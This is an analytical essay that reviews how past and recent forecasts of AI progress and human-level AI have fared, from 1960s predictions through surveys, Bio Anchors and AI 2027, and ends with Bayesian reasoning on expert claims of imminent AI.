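Most early AI papers don't mention when human-level AI might arrive. Claude Shannon, who had helped write the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people was a long way off, if it ever came. In a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky said that an IBM 704 with more memory could possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704. Minsky also offered to bet that the machine could read printed letters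 faster than a human. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who admitted he was no expert on computers, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

The best evidence of ordinary expert opinion is a 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post by Armstrong and Sotala, gives the number who chose each option for when computers would reach adult human intelligence:

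- 5 years: 0
- 10 years: 1
- 20 years: 16
- 50 years: 20
- More than 50 years: 26

The 50-year mark passed in 2022, so 37 of the 63 respondents predicted human-level AI too early. The largest group expected it to take more than 50 years and has been right so far. Only 17 expected it within 20 years, as Simon had in 1960. The options were crude, since nobody could choose 30 or 40 years, and the survey apparently didn't ask how confident people were. Still, it suggests that the famous optimists were not typical of their field. As a commenter argues in *Isn’t this article highly susceptible to hindsight bias?*, a cautious forecast from the 1960s had little chance of becoming famous.

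Muehlhauser guesses that he might well have been fooled himself if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject, mostly talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. He acknowledges that this is hard to know in hindsight.

### The retreat after 1973

In 1973 James Lighthill wrote a report that the British government used to justify ending its support for AI research at all but two universities. The American defence research agency DARPA cut its AI funding at about the same time. Historians disagree about how badly the field as a whole suffered, and Nils Nilsson calls 1975–1985 its "boomtimes". But the historians Muehlhauser read agree that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had begun to realise how hard human-level AI would be.

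After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility. Only three individual forecasts in the collection Muehlhauser examined were made between 1971 and 1992, and all three were estimates of when computers would match the processing power of the human brain.

Companies invested heavily in AI again in the early 1980s, but mostly in expert systems, which imitate a specialist's decisions on a narrow task. One was saving the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Senior researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, during the boom, to warn colleagues against overselling the field again. Expert systems disappointed many of their backers, but this was not another failed forecast of human-level AI.

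### A sceptic who went too far

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known critic of the early optimists. In a 1965 RAND report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that AI research kept repeating a cycle of early success, grand claims and unexpected difficulty. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too, and that decent chess computers were still a long way off. He reasoned that people rely on context to understand ambiguous sentences and recognise objects through processes they are not aware of, while the programs of the time could do neither. Armstrong and colleagues find this astoundingly prescient for someone with no background in computing, and Muehlhauser agrees that Dreyfus was largely right, for roughly the right reasons.

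But Dreyfus also thought that computers might be close to the limit of what they could do. He wrote that "nothing directly" could be done towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to think about non-digital machines. Armstrong and colleagues count this as a serious error, because by 2014 digital computers could beat everyone at chess, produce understandable translations of most texts and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

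Dreyfus later said that he had never claimed AI was impossible. Armstrong and colleagues dismiss this as reinterpretation after the fact. Muehlhauser is more sympathetic, noting that in the 1965 report Dreyfus clearly often used "digital computer" to mean one that people had programmed with the methods of the day. On that reading he was wrong about much less, because translation improved mainly after researchers turned to methods that learn from data. Chess still counts against him, since the computer that won in 1997 relied heavily on the old method of searching through possible moves. Dreyfus's 1965 view of the near future held up well for decades, but his conclusion, taken literally, ruled out AI on the kind of machine it runs on today.

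Other sceptics doubted rapid progress for bad reasons. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that one of Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal mathematics rules out machine intelligence. He seems never to have explained why the theorem wouldn't rule out human intelligence too.

### Ninety-five predicted dates

Judging how forecasters did as a group takes more than a few famous cases. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed a database that two researchers had compiled for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The researchers had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some indication of when a machine would match human cognitive abilities.

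Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the median answer to a survey, and any year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance. Some people had predicted partial AI or superintelligence rather than human-level AI, and he used their dates unchanged. He also had to decide what people meant by phrases such as "within thirty years". The database lists 62 of the predictions as coming from experts in relevant fields and 33 from journalists, writers and other non-experts.

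Twenty-one of the expert predictions (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the non-expert ones (39%). Among predictions of dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that expertise helped. They had expected this, because experts do best at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on, and nobody gets feedback on predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. They also point out that we can often predict how long hard work will take, but not when someone will have a new idea. Mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, for example, and human-level AI might need several new ideas of that kind.

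They also tested a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The theory did badly, with only 12 of 55 predictions falling within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

When Armstrong and Sotala compared predictions by experts and non-experts in 2012, human-level AI had not arrived, so every prediction that had come due was wrong, and nobody could check the rest. Their data could therefore show that the two groups gave similar dates, but not that they were equally accurate, as Armstrong and Sotala partly acknowledge. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, adds that non-experts may have got their dates from experts, and that errors in the analysis had put the finding of similar dates in doubt.

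### What changed when AI Impacts cleaned the data

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a revised version of the dataset with 65 predictions. The group removed surveys, duplicates, statements that were not about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few predictions that the original had missed.

AI Impacts also interpreted the statements differently from Armstrong. He could date "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, because he might treat the second as a range and take its midpoint. AI Impacts instead recorded the year by which each statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not and, where possible, the latest year at which it implied that such AI was still less likely than not.

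In the revised data, people writing before and after 2000 put human-level AI about equally far ahead. But all six predictions from before 1980 put it less than 30 years away, which was the median for the whole set. If each had a 50% chance of falling below the median, the chance that all six would is only 1.6% (0.5⁶). This supports the common view that early experts predicted human-level AI too soon, at least among those who published predictions.

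Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like all the others, and took this as a sign that the newer ones might suffer from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that this inference is mistaken. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By the end of 2010, all three 10-year predictions have failed, but only two of the 20-year predictions and one of the 30-year predictions. The failed predictions have shorter timelines on average than the full set, even though people made the same predictions each time. If failed predictions look the same as the full set, then newer predictions probably differ from older ones. This objection seems right, though 15 failures are too few to show much about how timelines are distributed.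 The direct comparison of predictions from before and after 2000 is better evidence that forecasters have not changed much.

### Why published dates tend to be early

Someone who expects human-level AI in twenty years is more likely to spend a career on it than someone who thinks it is a century away. So AI researchers may have been unusually optimistic before they entered the field, even if they now know more about it than anyone else. Consistent with this, AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that among predictions since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers working specifically on general AI and 2051 for other AI researchers. The first group may also have known something the second did not, so the 18-year gap is better read as a rough upper limit on this bias than as a measurement of it.

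Predictions that AI will come soon are also more likely to be published. A book about AI arriving in ten years is more exciting than one about AI arriving in a hundred, and people who expect it soon have more reason to write about it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives examples of how people who collect predictions can make this bias worse. The futurist Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in conversation. The original database of predictions included Kurzweil's side of the bet but left out Kapor's. It also included several people who had said that AI would come within 70 years, but not people in the same group who had answered "much later" or "never".

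Surveys should suffer less from publication bias, because people usually agree to take part before they see the questions. When AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people, three of the surveys had medians 7 to 23 years later than the statements, and the other four showed little or no difference. AI Impacts roughly estimates that publication bias makes the median less than a decade too early, in addition to whatever bias comes from optimists entering the field. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the recent short-range forecasts it checked had overestimated progress, and it notes that such forecasts have a similar problem.

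### Has AI always been twenty years away?

Some of this record fits the old joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. About a third of the 95 predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead, and I. J. Good kept predicting it about that far ahead for over a decade. But the other two-thirds of the predictions were shorter or longer. From the early 1970s to the early 1990s, few experts offered any date, and the most common answer in the 1972 survey was more than 50 years.

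There were also fewer known failures than the joke implies, because only 15 of the 95 predictions had expired when Armstrong and Sotala scored them in 2012. Nobody could know yet whether the other 80 were wrong. The failures were less independent than they might appear. People who talk to each other can easily make the same mistake, and Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the revised collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012.

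More of the predicted dates have passed since then, and by late 2026 no system had reached human level by the definitions forecasters usually use. But the median date in Armstrong's coding was 2030, so at least half of the 95 predictions were still for future years. In AI Impacts' version, the median year by which human-level AI was predicted to be more likely than not was 2037. A 2012 prediction that human-level AI was twenty years away meant 2032, close to the Metaculus median of about 2033 from early 2026.

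## How well have forecasters done on AI since 2016?

AI forecasts made since 2016 are much easier to check than those from the 1960s, because researchers now often ask for a probability and a date and measure AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. The forecasts that can already be checked mostly concern benchmarks and other narrow tasks, since few people predicted that AGI would arrive by now. Some of these forecasts were badly wrong, and the worst errors, in 2021 and 2022, came from underestimating progress.

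### The 2016 expert survey

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay or beating the best human players at Angry Birds. For each task, the experts estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the task was feasible. Feasible meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do the task in less than a year if it chose to.

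Levermore (2023) scored the median answers six and a half years later. To allow for the extra year, he looked only at what the experts had expected within five and a half years. He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, and estimated that the experts had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. He also calculated what they would have scored if all their dates had been later or earlier.

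| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every task takes 1.5 times as long as the experts said | 0.26 (0.27 in his detailed results) |
| Every task takes 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| The experts' own dates | 0.21 |
| Every task arrives 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every task arrives 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

The experts' own dates did best, so as a group they seem to have judged the overall speed of progress well. They were less good at telling the tasks apart. Giving every task a 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored about 0.22, almost as good as the experts. Levermore's method may partly explain this, because he rounded their probabilities down. If they gave a task a 10% chance by year three and 50% by year ten, he counted that as 10%. When he shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which he takes as slight evidence that the experts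 knew which areas would advance fastest, but he reports only one shuffle. AI advanced faster than the experts forecast in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

The answers also depended on how Grace phrased the question. When she asked how long it would take AI to have a 50% chance of composing a top-forty song, the median answer was ten years, but when she asked for the chance that AI would do it within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%.

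### The same questions in 2022

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly new respondents. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander writes that he would be in awe of the 2016 experts if he had not seen the 2022 answers. By his count, AI achieved nine tasks earlier than the 2022 experts expected, and none on time or late. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being achieved that soon.

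AI could already do some of those tasks. In 2019, the year the 2016 experts had predicted, the program Pluribus beat top poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion. Grace kept the poker question so that the two surveys would match, and the 2022 experts answered 2027. Perhaps they misread the question because they assumed nobody would ask about something AI could already do. But they did no better on five tasks that AI couldn't yet do when they answered. ChatGPT could do all five three months later, while the experts had expected them to take between four and ten years.

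Alexander suspects that many experts simply chose a number of years that sounded right for a problem of that difficulty. If people always say a certain kind of task is six years away, they will predict 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI manages the task in 2023, the first prediction will look much better than the second, even though both came from the same habit. The survey answers partly fit this pattern, because the predicted date for the median task moved three years later in the six years between surveys. If Alexander is right, the 2016 experts' good score was partly luck.

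The surveys also included tasks that sounded much harder. In 2016 the experts' median date for AI proving new theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066, and they gave it a 10% chance by 2026. According to Zvi's *AI #189*, OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics in October 2026. The next month, according to Zvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. If even a few of these proofs hold up, AI reached this milestone about 40 years before the median date. The median alone would not have shown that the experts thought this was possible.

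### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, started a contest to forecast AI's best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that his research group had released. The best score at the time was 6.9%. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%, as Steinhardt reports in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022).

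The forecasters had assigned probabilities to the full range of possible results, and they considered one as high as 50.3% very unlikely. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, where they expected 57.1% and AI reached about 68%. AI improved slightly faster than they expected at recognising what happens in videos, and slightly more slowly at recognising images altered to fool it.

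Steinhardt thinks the typical AI researcher would have done even worse. In 2021, he was surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025. Hypermind's website limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, but this doesn't explain the miss. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought afterwards that the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, with no such limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

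However, the miss was this large only because the 50.3% result came out on the exact date the forecasts were for. Had it come out a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. Forecasters would have misjudged the technology just as badly, but their error would not have shown up in the scoring for another year.

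Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. His *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that AI scored 69.6% on MATH, close to the middle of his range, and that he also did reasonably well on MMLU. He thinks the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. Steinhardt suggests that experts forecast better when they write down numbers and have some reason to be careful than when they talk casually about the future. This is plausible, but results on two questions are weak evidence for it.

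Metaculus has a longer record. The forecaster Vasco Grilo compared its forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with those of a simple formula that estimates an event's chances from how often it has happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. Alexander notes that AI may be unusually hard to predict, or people may ask harder questions about it.

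### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accurate short-term forecasters have different views about long-term dangers. They asked 172 questions, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 to have known outcomes.

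On AI, both groups expected too little. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| AI outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
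| Average of the four | 24.6% | 9.7% |

They made the opposite mistake on climate technology, overestimating progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

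So the experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both technologies, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. If this is again because optimists are more likely to enter a field, the experts' knowledge may explain less of their better results on AI than it appears to from the table.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

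But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change algorithm must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, so it presumably made up for this on other questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these median forecasts beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that they beat the trend algorithm.

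The institute also compared each person's accuracy on these questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These results therefore don't support trusting either low or high estimates of AI risk because good forecasters hold them, though 38 questions may be too few to reveal a link. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

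### Bio Anchors

The best-known AI timeline of the early 2020s came from a calculation rather than a survey. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a report usually called Bio Anchors, in which her model's median date for AGI was in the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander argues that most of her assumptions held up very well but that the date no longer seems plausible.

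Cotra's model compares how much computation it would take to train an AGI with how much is available. GPT-3, the most advanced system in 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Nobody knew how many an AGI would need, so she took a weighted average of five guesses based on biology, such as the idea that it might need about as much computing capacity as a human brain. She then estimated how fast the available computation would grow. This depends on how much companies spend, how quickly computing gets cheaper, and algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that get the same result from fewer operations. Multiplying these together gives the growth in "effective" computation. If an AGI needs *N* times as much effective computation as the largest existing system, and effective computation grows by a factor of *g* each year, then the wait in years is

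t = ln *N* / ln *g*

The full model is more complicated, because each part is uncertain and growth rates can change, but this is the basic idea.

According to Alexander, Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, and so more or less foresaw the giant data centres of the following years. Her big error was assuming that algorithmic progress would make computation about 30% more productive each year. The research group Epoch later estimated the figure at about 200%, which means tripling. Over ten years, 30% annual growth multiplies the value of each operation by about 14, while tripling every year multiplies it by about 59,000.

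Suppose that an AGI needs a trillion times GPT-3's effective computation, and that raw computation grows 3.6-fold a year, as Epoch estimates. With Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, effective computation grows about 4.7-fold a year and the wait is 18 years, compared with about 10.8-fold and less than 12 years with Epoch's rate. Cotra also didn't account for companies training their models for longer, and Alexander adds that her smaller errors all pushed the date in the same direction.

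Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about algorithmic progress. It measured how much computation researchers needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and found that the amount halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by about 68% a year. She then lowered the rate, because she thought progress on a narrow test with a clear score would probably be faster than progress towards a transformative system. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to discover, than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

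The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two uncertain numbers. Alexander thinks this complaint was broadly right, although Nostalgebraist was mainly worried about a different number, the future price of computing. Tom Davidson's updated model, published in 2023, allowed for AI speeding up AI research and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra's own median had moved to 2040 by 2022.

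None of this shows that a forecast of the 2050s is wrong. Alexander says that current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, except among people who expect today's methods to fail. But the 2026 answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply a median in the 2050s, under a demanding definition of AGI. We can score only the model's inputs, and the worst of them was much too pessimistic about progress.

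### AI 2027 and other forecasts for 2025

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported in February 2026 that progress had run at 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure that combines very different results. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. They also expected a leading company to be worth $500 billion by June, and OpenAI reached that value in October. But OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.

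The worst results were on how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project's scenario overestimated how much AI was already helping when it was written. METR later ran a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. By the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project thought the speed-up had only reached the scenario's starting level. It argues that the grade is therefore somewhat unfair, since a wrong starting point makes later progress look too slow. That is a reasonable defence of its view of the trend, but readers also relied on the starting point.

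The overall figure of 65% also depends on Lifland and Kokotajlo's choice to average over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those were about computing power, which they consider less informative. They also graded themselves, although they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet. They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, including that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. One clear exception was the top American company's lead over its rivals, which they had imagined would be three to nine months but was two months at most.

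The scenario's main forecasts for 2026 are for the end of the year, so it can't be fully graded yet. It predicts that by then AI will make AI software research 1.9 times as fast, and that the leading company will have $55 billion in annualized revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. This suggests that the research figure may be roughly right for one company, though METR was measuring something broader.

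Two other ambitious forecasts have been partly graded. In 2021, before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting each year up to 2026. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that someone who missed the essay's date could take it for a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history of the years since. Alexander helped to write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as still open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade.

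A survey by the website AI Digest provides a larger test of forecasts for 2025. Most of its 421 respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the actual outcomes.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
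| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
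| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters did well on benchmarks. They were nearly exact on two, too low on two and too high on one. Faulty problems may have held down scores on SWE-bench Verified, though Epoch AI doubted it. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Cotra came third, forecasting the next year very well despite the error in her long-range model.

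Other people who expected rapid progress were too optimistic even about benchmarks. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought there were fairly good arguments that by August 2025 AI could complete, half the time, METR's programming tasks that take a person eight hours. GPT-5, released that month, could do so only for tasks that take about three hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concludes that progress that year was still perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate.

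### Missed dates from company leaders

Some heads of AI companies made bolder claims. In 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year." In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code." In *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of such statements, the blogger jessicata judged Musk's mostly false and Amodei's false in the sense that matters.

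Musk's claim is hard to defend, since AI in 2025 still failed at many things that ordinary people can do. Amodei's is less clear, because he did not say which code he meant. If he meant all lines of code, someone could make the claim true with a program that prints millions of useless lines. jessicata thinks a better measure is the code that large technology companies adopt, and expects AI's share of it was below 90% at the time. One of her readers argued that Amodei was talking about jobs and so probably meant economically useful code, but also thought he was probably wrong.

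More of these dates are about to pass. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as being smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year, and otherwise "next year for sure". In November 2026 Zvi still called AI remarkably bad at writing. Anthropic expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. That forecast will be harder to score, because a system might match a prizewinner on any task that takes a few days but not be able to do the years of work behind a prize.

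We can't calculate an error rate for company leaders from these examples, because nobody has scored everything that Musk or Amodei said about AI. The collection also includes predictions by sceptics and cautious people. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four tasks from a list of hard ones by the end of 2025. jessicata had expected a certain kind of word puzzle to remain difficult, but was wrong.

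### Benchmarks and real work

In 2021 and 2022, even well-paid forecasters greatly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. By 2025, many forecasters were enthusiasts who had seen those earlier surprises, and their errors went both ways. Many people now say that forecasters underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate how much it will change the world, but the first half of that claim fits 2025 much less well than it fits 2021 and 2022.

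AI companies earned nearly twice as much revenue as the AI Digest respondents expected, even though these respondents were probably more bullish than almost anyone else. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but this explains only part of the error. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure was $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling would have brought it to only $19.2 billion, still less than the companies earned. Respondents also gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did. But they expected the public to worry more than it did, and *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was helping researchers.

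The best evidence for the second half comes from work inside AI companies. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google released in autumn 2026. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks at OpenAI that would take a person about 16 minutes, and on tasks at Google that would take about nine. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine hours and six hours.

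Part of this gap comes from how METR measures the length of a task. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, but a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applied, benchmarks would overstate real ability about three- or fourfold. That is still a substantial error, but AI could make up the difference in less than a year if real-world ability kept pace with benchmarks. Naam argues that it does not, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, though four months at one company is a short period from which to judge a trend.

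*AI 2027* does worse in this comparison. Naam puts its original projection at more than 100 times the real figure. Lifland and Kokotajlo have since said that a graph they published with the scenario contained an error, and that a more typical version of their model gives about three working weeks at the end of 2026. That is still around 450 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, so neither the error nor a factor of ten for specialists comes close to explaining the difference.

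Critics had given reasons to expect such a gap. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that computers can check the answers to METR's tasks, that the tasks don't require working with anyone else, and that mistakes are rarely penalized. METR acknowledges all of this. The figures are also imprecise. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks half the time, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the true figure could be from 5 to 66 hours.

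Whether a forecast came true can also depend on the success rate required. In 2025 the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that AI would be able to work on its own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours at a 50% success rate but only four hours at 80%, so his prediction held only at the lower rate. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, would require an even higher success rate, since employers usually want work that is right nearly every time.

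The political writer Richard Hanania made a broader version of the argument in November 2026. He thinks that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been right, which makes the lack of economic growth, job losses or changes to daily life even more puzzling. Zvi gave a very different picture the same month in *AI #195*, writing that AI was advancing "scary fast" and that, if trends continued, AI able to do all remote work might or might not arrive within a year.

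Zvi was describing what might come next, so he and Hanania could both be right. Most forecasts of an economic transformation were for 2027 or later, and new technologies have often taken decades to raise productivity. Hanania's point counts most against people who expected large effects by now, such as the commentator who said in 2025 that a single AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. His point is also compatible with the surprise about revenue, because the three companies' $30.4 billion was almost five times what they had been earning a year earlier but only about a thousandth of the size of the American economy.

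## How much should a track record change the estimate of a near-term date?

AI forecasters have been wrong in both directions. Simon and Good expected human-level AI decades too soon, while the professionals who forecast AI's mathematics scores in 2021 gave numbers that were far too low. Someone who hears that transformative AI is less than ten years away has to decide how much this record should change their estimate. They can work this out with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

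### What the word "soon" is worth

Suppose that, before hearing from any experts, a planner gives a technology a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. Statisticians call this estimate a prior. Experts then say the technology is coming soon. How much the planner should change the estimate depends on how often experts say "soon" when a technology will arrive within ten years, and how often they say it when it won't.

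Suppose these rates are 60% and 30%. In 1,000 such situations, the technology would be near in 100, and experts would announce it in 60 of those. It would not be near in the other 900, but experts would announce it in 270 of them anyway. So 60 of the 330 announcements would be right, and the planner's estimate should rise to 18%:

P = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.06 / 0.33 ≈ 18%

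More than four in five of these experts' announcements are wrong, but an announcement still nearly doubles the planner's estimate, because the experts say "soon" twice as often when it is true as when it is false. The table shows the results for other rates.

| Experts say "soon" when it is true | Experts say "soon" when it is false | Estimate after they say "soon" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | 31% |
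| 60% | 30% | 18% |
| 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 30% | 60% | 5% |

If experts say "soon" equally often whether or not it is true, their saying so is no evidence and the planner should stay at 10%. A sceptic who proves that the experts know nothing has given us a reason to ignore them, but not a reason to believe the opposite. The estimate falls below 10% only if experts say "soon" more often when it is false. This could happen if people who were close to building the technology kept quiet to protect a secret, while people who were far from it talked to raise money.

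We can also estimate only one of the two rates from the historical record. Human-level AI has never arrived, so nobody knows how often experts would say "soon" if it were near. We have some evidence on how often they say it when it is false, and that rate is lower than sceptics tend to assume. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, 17 of 63 (27%) expected human-level AI within 20 years, and only one expected it within ten. If most experts don't say "soon" when the technology is far away, it means more when many of them do. However, AI companies now have commercial reasons to say "soon", so the rate of false predictions may well have risen since 1972.

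The size of the change also depends on whether experts reached their views separately. If three experts with rates of 60% and 30% all said "soon" independently, the planner's estimate would rise from 10% to 47%, but it would rise only to 18% if two of them were repeating the third. The same caution applies to failed forecasts, since many came from a few small circles of people.

### Seventy years without success

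The planner needs a basis for the 10%. If we know only how many times something has failed, we can use the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(*n* + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the share of successes. Without the imaginary success, the estimate would be zero for anything that had never happened.

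Counting from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, researchers had gone 70 years without building human-level AI by 2026. The rule gives them a 1/72 chance, or 1.4%, of succeeding in the next year. Each further failure lowers the yearly chance slightly, so the chance of ten more failures in a row is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81 ≈ 88%

This leaves a 12% chance of success within ten years. If a record of complete failure is all we know, it still supports a modest chance of success in the next decade.

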